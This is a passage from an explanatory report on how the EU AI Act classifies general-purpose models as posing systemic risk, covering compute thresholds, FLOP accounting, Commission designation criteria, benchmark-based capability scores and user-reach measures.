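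This case is the closest to systemic risk in the financial sense, because many institutions depend on the same component and fail together. The fault spreads through the value chain and affects the EU market by keeping suitable workers out of jobs. It is harder to say whether the bias is specific to high-impact capabilities.

Hacker and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether larger models are more biased. Some training methods reduce obvious bias in larger models, but one line of research found that subtler bias increased with size in two families of models. They conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. That argument is weaker than their description of the harm, because wide use concerns only reach, and Article 3(65) also requires the risk to be specific to capabilities. An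 employer sorting thousands of applications may also prefer a cheaper model that is no longer among the most advanced.

The Canadian company's model is below the compute threshold, so the company would not have to assess this bias as a systemic risk unless the model had high-impact capabilities anyway or the Commission designated it. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would cover the recruitment tools from December 2027, but they would apply to each tool separately. A check of the Danish firm's tool could find the bias without revealing that hundreds of other employers were rejecting the same people.

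### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important systems. The Act's rules for models would apply to this arrangement only if it counted as placing the model on the EU market.

If it did, Mythos would easily meet the first part of the definition, because a model at the frontier of hacking ability has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its limited number of users would not prevent it from having a significant impact on the EU market, because Article 3(65) accepts reasonably foreseeable harm to public security as an alternative to reach. A successful attack on banks or hospitals would meet that condition.

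The limited access makes the third part harder to apply, since few firms could build products on the model. But the risk only has to be able to spread at scale, and it could if Anthropic widened access or someone stole the model. The Code lists release strategy and vulnerability to theft among the sources of systemic risk. Under the Code, providers should also consider the balance between attack and defence, which matters here because the skill that helps a criminal break into a hospital can also help the hospital find the flaw first.

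Hacker and colleagues suggest that nearly perfect guardrails could keep a model from being classified as posing systemic risk. If so, Anthropic might argue that restricted access should count too. But Anthropic could lift the restrictions at any time, so it makes more sense to classify the model and treat them as a way of reducing its risk. The bar for classification also rises as the most advanced models improve. In a few years Mythos might fall below it, but any organisation that had failed to repair its software would still be vulnerable to Mythos.

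### Does the term give false confidence?

Carey argues that the AI Act makes uncertainty part of the law instead of reducing it. Legislators borrowed the term "systemic risk" from finance, widened it late in the negotiations, and left people outside the legislature, including the companies that build the models, to decide much of what it means. He warns that complying with the resulting duties may make a model appear safe when nobody has established what the risks are.

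Carey uses EU limits on the mesh size of fishing nets to show how a rule can outlast the science behind it. The limits were supposed to protect fish stocks by sparing the smaller fish. Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch the largest fish, which were the most likely to produce large offspring. Fisheries scientists had far more data than anyone has about general-purpose AI, so regulators should expect some of their current assumptions about systemic risk to prove wrong as well.

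In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) argues that the Act uses systemic risk as if it were a settled concept, although researchers and policymakers still dispute it. She also objects that the Act treats the risk mainly as a technical property of a model and neglects the institutions that use the model. A company could then pass every technical test while the conditions that lead to harm remained.

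Supporters can reply that the Code makes the term much more concrete. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. For each of the four specified risks, a provider must write scenarios of how harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity. It must also define measurable levels of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. An engineer can work from these instructions, but would have little idea what to test from Article 3(65) alone.

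The reply also answers part of Khutsishvili's objection. Recital 110 mentions misuse, access to tools and how a provider releases a model, and the Code adds human oversight and the vulnerability of the people or places a model might affect. The Act therefore doesn't treat systemic risk as purely technical. Her objection is stronger in practice, because a model's provider may know little about how hundreds of other firms use it.

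The Code does less to fix the unstable definition. It repeats the three parts of Article 3(65) without settling what "specific" means or when a model stops being one of the most advanced. It also cannot show that a provider's estimates are correct. Whether the system creates false confidence is partly an empirical question, and neither Carey nor Khutsishvili offers evidence that regulators or customers have trusted a dangerous model because it complied. Both wrote before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules.

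Hacker and colleagues propose amending the Act to define systemic risk by the scale and spread of the harm, whatever model it came from, and to set separate thresholds to determine which providers have the stricter duties. Legislators could still exempt small companies or older models to save effort, but the law would no longer imply that exempt models cannot cause systemic harm.

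## Training compute as the dividing line

The definition of systemic risk leaves much to interpretation, but a provider can usually tell which tier its model belongs to from the compute used to train it. Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must then notify the European Commission. The threshold dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. Governments and researchers have asked the Commission to update the threshold, but so far it has not changed it.

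### Notifying the Commission

In principle, evaluators should use benchmarks and other technical tools to establish whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The presumption that a model has them allows the stricter duties to begin before anyone has done so. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the presumption currently applies only if a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP or if someone makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission could add other triggers, such as a benchmark score, but until it does, training compute is the only one for a newly trained model.

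The Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before it starts the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which the model acquires its general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider arrived at it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold should keep checking its compute, even after release. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can place the model in the upper tier anyway and fine the provider.

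According to *Recital 112* of the Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this early notice tells the AI Office which models are coming and lets providers start discussing them with the office early. Early notice matters most for open-source models, because some protective measures are harder to put in place after a provider releases the parameters.

### Calculating the total

The training compute of a language model is usually estimated as C ≈ 6 × P × D, or six operations per parameter per training token. About two of these occur in the forward pass, in which the model reads a token and predicts the next one. The other four occur in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter is used to process every token.

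Meta's Llama 3.1 family has models on both sides of the threshold:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | About 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | About 14 times lower |
| The Canadian company's model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 37 per cent lower |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | About 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Nearly 4 times higher |

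Meta trained its two models on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of the difference in training compute comes from the number of parameters. The Canadian company could train its model on another 8.8 trillion tokens before the model reached the threshold.

Pre-training is only part of the total. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page says that providers must include the computation for all activities intended to make the model more capable before deployment, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives more detail:

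| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
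| Training a larger model from which this one learns | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that grade answers during training | No |

The rule on discarded samples can make a large difference. Suppose the Canadian company uses a model with 70 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of practice problems, and keeps the best trillion. Writing requires only forward passes, so it takes about

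2 × 70 billion × 10 trillion = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

Training on the trillion tokens the company keeps takes another 4.2 × 10^23 floating-point operations. Writing the problems would therefore add about three times as much compute to its total as training on them, and most of the compute used for writing would go to material the company discarded.

Providers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin doesn't matter for the Canadian company, whose true total could be at most about 8.2 × 10^24. But a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 might have used 1.1 × 10^25 and be over the threshold without knowing it. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, which would at least let it check close cases.

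Under the guidelines, providers count compute differently for the 10^23 FLOP test that helps identify general-purpose models, so one model can have two correct totals. For this test, a provider includes only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters, which excludes generating synthetic data but includes training on it.

### Arguing for an exception

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue, when it notifies, that the model is an exception, either because it does not have high-impact capabilities or because it has them but poses no systemic risk due to its specific characteristics.

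The European Commission wants benchmark results as evidence for the first claim. A model still in training has none, so the provider can forecast them from the performance of smaller models. The Commission also advises providers to describe the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notification and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A disappointing model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one at 10^26. But the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so raising some doubt would not be enough.

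The second claim is harder to make, because the Commission doesn't accept safety measures as grounds for an exception. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and its provider has to keep assessing and reducing them. The Commission therefore rejects the suggestion by Hacker and colleagues that nearly perfect guardrails could keep a model out of the upper tier, though the Court of Justice could still disagree. The guidelines give no example of a characteristic that would justify an exception.

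Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The provider has to meet the stricter duties in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end when the Commission informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. For example, if the Canadian company won an exception for a later model because it did poorly at programming, and then trained the model further until it was excellent at programming, the company would have to notify the Commission again.

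### The case for counting compute

Recital 111 calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do. The main advantage of using compute is that a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test.

A model's total training compute also doesn't depend on how anyone tests it. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were far apart, but its training compute was the same both times.

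Another reason to use compute is that large training runs are expensive. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, infers that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A university laboratory or small start-up won't cross the threshold by accident, so the threshold exempts most small developers without a rule about company size. Developers above it can usually afford evaluations and security staff.

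All of this would be useless if compute had little to do with capability. Epoch AI's work provides some evidence that it does. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. To check the method, it treats some known models as if their compute were unknown and compares its estimates with the true values:

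| Model | True training compute | Estimate from benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

On average, the estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent range from 1.1 to 5. Training compute varies among these models by a factor of nearly 40, so the relationship is real and useful for separating large models from small ones, but it is much less reliable near a threshold. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are both below 10^25 but score like models above it. The Canadian company's model is the same size as Llama 3 70B and was trained on the same amount of data, so it could easily score that way too.

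Epoch AI also fitted its curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. The check therefore shows that compute predicts scores reasonably well among models built with similar methods, but not that training with 10^25 FLOP produces the same capability in 2026 as it did in 2023.

Developers can also count their compute more easily than anyone else can verify it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to develop the capacity to check compute claims. The request is reasonable, since a provider could keep a model out of the upper tier by understating its compute, without anyone outside the company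 noticing.

### Capability that the count misses

Critics made the main technical objections before the duties took effect. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025), a legal news summary, names efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as the developments that undermine compute thresholds.

Efficiency is the most general of these. Researchers keep finding better training methods and better ways of selecting data, so developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of capability. The effect compounds. Suppose that a certain capability required 10^25 FLOP in the first year, and that training then became three or six times as efficient every year:

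| Years later | Compute needed if efficiency triples each year | Compute needed if efficiency rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

At the higher rate, the compute needed to match the model would fall below even the 10^23 test for general-purpose models after three years. A developer could then match the original model and conclude from the numerical tests alone that Chapter V did not apply.

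The figures in the table are illustrative. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size, because researchers have to infer the rate by comparing models from different years, and their estimates depend on the models and benchmarks they choose. The two rates differ by a factor of two, but the results after three years differ by a factor of eight. Progress may also be faster for some abilities than for others, so the table does not show that any particular small model of 2026 equals GPT-4 in every respect.

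Distillation allows a developer to transfer some of a large model's ability to a small one. The small model, or student, learns from the outputs of the large one, its parent. Because the guidelines leave out the parent's training, the student's official total can be very low. Suppose a firm has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens of examples and adds them to the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters:

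| Step | Compute |
|---|---|
| Writing the examples: 2 × 405 billion × 1 trillion | 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Training the small model: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Total that counts | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Training the parent, which does not count | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

The student's total is less than a sixth of the threshold, though it learned from a model well above the threshold. A practical argument for excluding the teacher's compute is that counting it would put every small firm that trained on a leading model's outputs in the upper tier, even if the resulting model was weak. But excluding it means the threshold will miss any student that learns a dangerous ability from its teacher.

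Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and longer reasoning often gives better results, as it did for Astra with the Standard harness. This additional computation takes place after training, so none of it counts towards the 10^25 threshold. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their scores.

Developers often teach models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The computation used for this counts toward the total under recital 111, because it happens before release and makes the model more capable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini is probably below 10^25 FLOP because of its small size, and puts GPT-4o at about 3.8 × 10^25. Both figures are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the presumption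 covers GPT-4o and not o1-mini, which had the higher average score in the trial by Burden and colleagues.

The same reversal has happened among OpenAI's flagship models. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. This makes it harder to rank leading models by compute, but it matters less for the AI Act, which only sets a threshold. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-5 could have used half as much and still been at more than three times the threshold.

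Someone can accept all these examples and still support a compute threshold, because the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below it. Benchmarks could catch more of these cases but would bring back the disputes over harnesses and effort settings. The objections are strongest against using compute alone, as the Act's automatic trigger for new models currently does.

### How many models are above the threshold

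Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that took an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more to train. It also lists 22 others that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. The list dates from about mid-2025, before the release of GPT-5, so the current number must be higher.

The list shows roughly who was affected when the duties began. Twelve developers trained the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. Twelve is within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the experts behind the Code of Practice expected, although the list may include models that their developers never placed on the EU market. Three of the models, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video. Epoch AI also looked for models in biology, audio and game-playing but found none above the threshold.

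Most of the totals are uncertain. Epoch AI rates nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. For example, it includes OpenAI's o1 because the model was probably built on something at least as capable as GPT-4o and OpenAI had enough hardware. A regulator would need better evidence than that before opening a case, so it matters that the provider has to report its own figure.

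Epoch AI counts training runs, so it treats a base model and its fine-tuned variants as one. The Commission similarly treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. Epoch AI's count includes Inflection-2, whose developer reported training compute of 10^25 FLOP. The Act requires more than 10^25 FLOP, so a model at exactly that figure would not meet the condition.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a level far above the EU's threshold. It counts a model as notable if it is highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, historically important or the best in its field.

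| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and more companies take part | About 80 | 528 |

These figures are projections from March and May 2025, and they vary widely because they depend heavily on investment. The estimates for 2030 also rely on very large assumptions, including a $200 billion training cluster in the median scenario. But even in the conservative scenario, the number rises about sixfold in three years.

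In the median scenario, the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was originally about half the training compute of the leading model. Three years of growth at that rate would bring the largest run to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 200 times the threshold. The threshold would then cover many ordinary models instead of only the very largest. Epoch AI concludes that regulators with a fixed compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

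### The revision that has not come

The Act addresses this problem in Article 51(3), under which the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law without sending the whole law back to legislators. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the article as a statutory duty, while the Commission's guidelines more cautiously describe the Commission as "empowered" to make changes. The two descriptions are compatible because the duty applies only when a change is necessary, and the Commission is the first to judge whether it is.

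*EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reports that the French government, in a document of 20 January 2025, asked the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria for the upper tier before the duties began on 2 August that year. The request was part of France's proposals for simplifying EU rules, which also included a pause in new legislation.

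By the summer, Germany had joined France in pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission intended to brief member states on its plans on 18 September 2025, at a meeting of their representatives on the European AI Board. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of digital rules because it could change the threshold on its own.

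The duties took effect in August with the threshold unchanged. In October the Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts on general-purpose models, one of them about compute thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a February summary based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission put the procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models first and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether that meant waiting until 2027.

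Two months later there was still no commitment to a new number. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. He called the issue an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market and still be predictable for companies.

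The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, but the threshold again stayed the same. When the AI Board met on 18 November, its agenda included a review of technological developments, but Uuk's account mentions no decision on compute. A copy of the European Commission's *Article 51* page from 23 November 2026 still gave the threshold as 10^25.

### Raising the threshold or keeping it

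The argument for raising the threshold is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 will usually be well behind them. Its provider still has to notify the Commission and then either meet the stricter duties or prove that it shouldn't have to. The AI Office has to read each file, so if dozens arrive, its staff will have less time for the models most likely to be dangerous.

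France also has an interest in helping the French company Mistral, which has two models above the threshold on Epoch AI's list, at about 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Tripling the threshold would remove the presumption for models of that size without affecting the largest American ones. This interest may influence how large an increase France would consider reasonable, though it doesn't make France's argument about outdated technology wrong.

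A large increase in the threshold would sharply reduce the number of models covered. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of those, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above 10^26. If the EU had raised the threshold to that figure in mid-2025, the presumption would no longer have applied to GPT-4.5 or Llama 3.1 405B.

One argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that a model doesn't become less dangerous when better models appear. Another is that developers now get more capability from 10^25 FLOP than they did in 2023, so legislators would have to lower the threshold if they wanted the presumption to track a fixed level of capability. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to consider both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency, which can support opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms make a model of a given size more capable,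 while cheaper computation lets more companies train one.

Companies may also value a fixed threshold because they plan large training runs many months ahead. Those with unremarkable models can ask for an exception, so a low threshold need not keep them in the upper tier permanently. But this depends on how willing the Commission is to grant exceptions, and the word "manifestly" suggests that it intends to be strict.

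If the threshold were raised, a model below the new figure, such as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would still belong in the upper tier if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. At present the provider of such a model must show that it is an exception, but with a higher threshold the Commission would have to find the model and establish that it belonged in the tier.

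## Designating models by capability and reach

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also place a general-purpose model in the AI Act's upper tier by designation, whatever its training compute. To do so, the Commission must show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider. The right-hand column applies them to the Canadian company's model, using invented user figures.

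| Criterion | The Canadian company's model |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | 70 billion |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | 15 trillion tokens |
| (c) Training compute, or signs of it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| (d) Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each type | Text |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Not yet tested |
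| (f) High impact on the EU market because of reach | 12,000 registered business users in the EU |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | 400,000 |

The annex doesn't specify how much weight each criterion carries or how many a model must meet. Recital 111, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* page, calls for an "overall assessment". The Commission can change the criteria by delegated act.

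Of the seven criteria, only point (f) contains a number. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The Canadian company is above that figure, but the presumption covers only that one criterion. The Commission would still have to decide whether to designate the model, and reaching 10,000 users would not by itself subject the company to stricter duties.

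The words "made available to" are also ambiguous. If a cloud company with 50,000 European business customers adds a model to its catalogue, the model is arguably available to all of them, even if only 200 ever use it.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can begin a designation on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts, requires them to be independent of AI providers, and reserves at least four-fifths of the places for nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), a press release of 1 June, reports that all 60 have been appointed for two-year terms.

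According to the University of Cambridge, they include Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who co-wrote the study on scoring generality, and José Hernández-Orallo, lead author of an earlier study of general-purpose models for the Joint Research Centre.

A simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, which means 31 if all 60 places are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks from when the alert is complete to process it, and can close it without taking any measures. The panel can therefore make the office look at a model but cannot classify the model.

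A majority vote protects providers from one expert's mistaken alarm but could also delay a justified one. Members can prepare an alert without being asked, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. A member who suspects a little-known model is dangerous would have to investigate it unpaid and then persuade 30 colleagues. The expert leading one of the panel's assigned tasks can ask the office to obtain information from a provider if a third of the panel backs the request, though the office can refuse.

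### Asking for reassessment

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation no sooner than six months after the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the law as amended in July 2026. The provider must present objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designated the Canadian company's model on 1 March 2027, the company could ask for reassessment from 1 September. If the Commission then upheld the designation on 1 December, the company could ask again from 1 June 2028.

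The company could point out that half of its business customers had left, or that several much better models had since appeared, which matters because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones. It couldn't simply repeat its argument that the Commission had been wrong in March. The Commission has to take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess the model.

### Combining benchmark scores

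Three of the outside studies that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025 propose ways to measure capability, harmful behaviour and reach.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine several benchmark scores into one number and compare it with the number for a reference model. They tested the idea on 33 models with four benchmarks:

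- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten possible answers
- GPQA-diamond, hard questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a mathematics test
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, uses this pattern to summarise many scores in a few numbers. It puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its spread, then finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In the trial, this sum captured 69 per cent of the variation, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The resulting formula multiplies each benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight, adds up the four results and subtracts 5.25. The weights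 are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

The study uses GPT-4o as its example of a reference model. The formula gives it a score of 0.98 with these rounded weights and 0.99 with the exact ones. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as the reference model.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score | High-impact? |
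|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Yes |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | No |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.0% | 36.9% | 25.5% | 77.4% | −0.33 | No |

Two of these results are the opposite of what the compute threshold gives. Qwen2.5 72B passes although it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and Llama 3.1 405B fails although it took nearly four times the threshold.

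To save money, a provider would run the cheapest test first. A model that scored below about 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro, such as Llama 3 70B, would need no further testing.

The choice of reference model matters more than the statistics. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two match or exceed o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the authorities but note that by July 2025, o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference than GPT-4o.

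The ranking stayed much the same when random errors were added to the scores or a benchmark was removed. But a stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable result near the threshold. Two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have lifted Mistral Large above GPT-4o.

The trial data also contain serious errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it often ran out of space before it could answer. Llama 2 7B is listed as scoring 8.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro but 73.3 per cent on the hardest mathematics questions, slightly more than o1-preview. The mathematics score is almost certainly a mistake, and it was also used to calculate the weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the trial as a proof of concept and say that a real version would have to be far more rigorous.

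### When the benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace a benchmark once the top three models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. They thought that HumanEval was plausibly saturated by May 2025 and that MMLU-Pro might be close. They chose level 5 of the MATH test because levels 1 to 4 were probably saturated already, but o3-mini's score of 95.2 per cent on level 5 leaves little room for higher scores. They considered GPQA-diamond clearly unsaturated in February 2025.

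Their full proposal adds two benchmarks in which a model works as an agent, MLE-bench for machine-learning engineering and SWE-bench Verified for repairing software. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The company's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it checked had tests that rejected correct solutions.

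The Commission has not adopted the method, so no authority is checking these benchmarks against the one-point rule, and it is uncertain which of them formally meet it. But a regulator would need to replace, or at least review, the four benchmarks used in the trial before using the method to identify the most advanced models of late 2026.

No model can have a combined score above 4.90, the result of a perfect score on all four tests. This cap matters because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by the most advanced models, so the threshold has to rise with them rather than stay at GPT-4o's 0.99. If the leading models and a merely good one all score about 97 per cent on every test, small errors determine which of them reach the threshold.

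Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and threshold every six months. Each new set of benchmarks would need new weights, and older models would need retesting before anyone could compare them with newer ones. A provider planning a training run would then not know which benchmarks or threshold would apply when the run finished.

### Tests of harmful behaviour

General ability is only part of what makes a model dangerous. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes also using safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful outputs or behaves in harmful ways. Under this proposal, a model with unremarkable general ability could enter the upper tier if it readily helped with cyberattacks.

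All models would first undergo cheap capability tests and a quick check for signs of manipulation or loss of control. Models above a set level, and those meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo more expensive tests for particular risks.

The available tests cover the Code of Practice's four specified risks unevenly. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing quite mature. Several projects are under way for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Tests for manipulation are at an early stage. One measures whether an AI can persuade another AI to hand over money, which is weak evidence about its effect on people.

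For loss of control, he cites a measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. That measures ability, but people may still be able to shut down an agent that can work alone for a day.

Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 sets of safety tests. Many of the sets are very narrow, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He also warns that fixed tests may miss unforeseen dangers and recommends having human experts try to make a model misbehave.

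Safety benchmarks can show that a model poses a particular danger, but a good result doesn't show that systemic risk is absent, since the model may refuse dangerous requests only because of safeguards that someone can later remove. The results are also hard to place under Annex XIII, because point (e) refers to evaluations of a model's capabilities, not of its tendency to cause harm. The Commission could amend the annex to include them.

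### Counting users

A model that millions of people use can do harm even if it isn't among the most capable. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) focus on biases that are minor in a single conversation but can gradually change public opinion when repeated across a large population. They consider these risks less severe than those of frontier capabilities, but almost certainly already present.

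They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Companies that offer access to a model would report three figures to the authorities every month:

- registered users of apps and websites
- unique internet addresses, where an app or website doesn't require registration
- users who connect their own software to the model through a programming interface (API)

A person would count as a user only after sending more than a minimum number of requests, so that one-off visits don't inflate the total. The authorities would then add up the figures for each model across all companies that offer it, including those hosting open models.

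API figures alone would miss many people, because one business customer may run an app with a million users. Under the proposal, the app's operator would report those users. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible. They reject surveys because people rarely know which version of a model they are using. They also reject download counts because these don't show how many people use a model.

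They expect a reasonable reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. Reach might become relevant to systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. The data needed to set either threshold precisely don't exist yet, so they suggest collecting reports for several months first. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require such reports.

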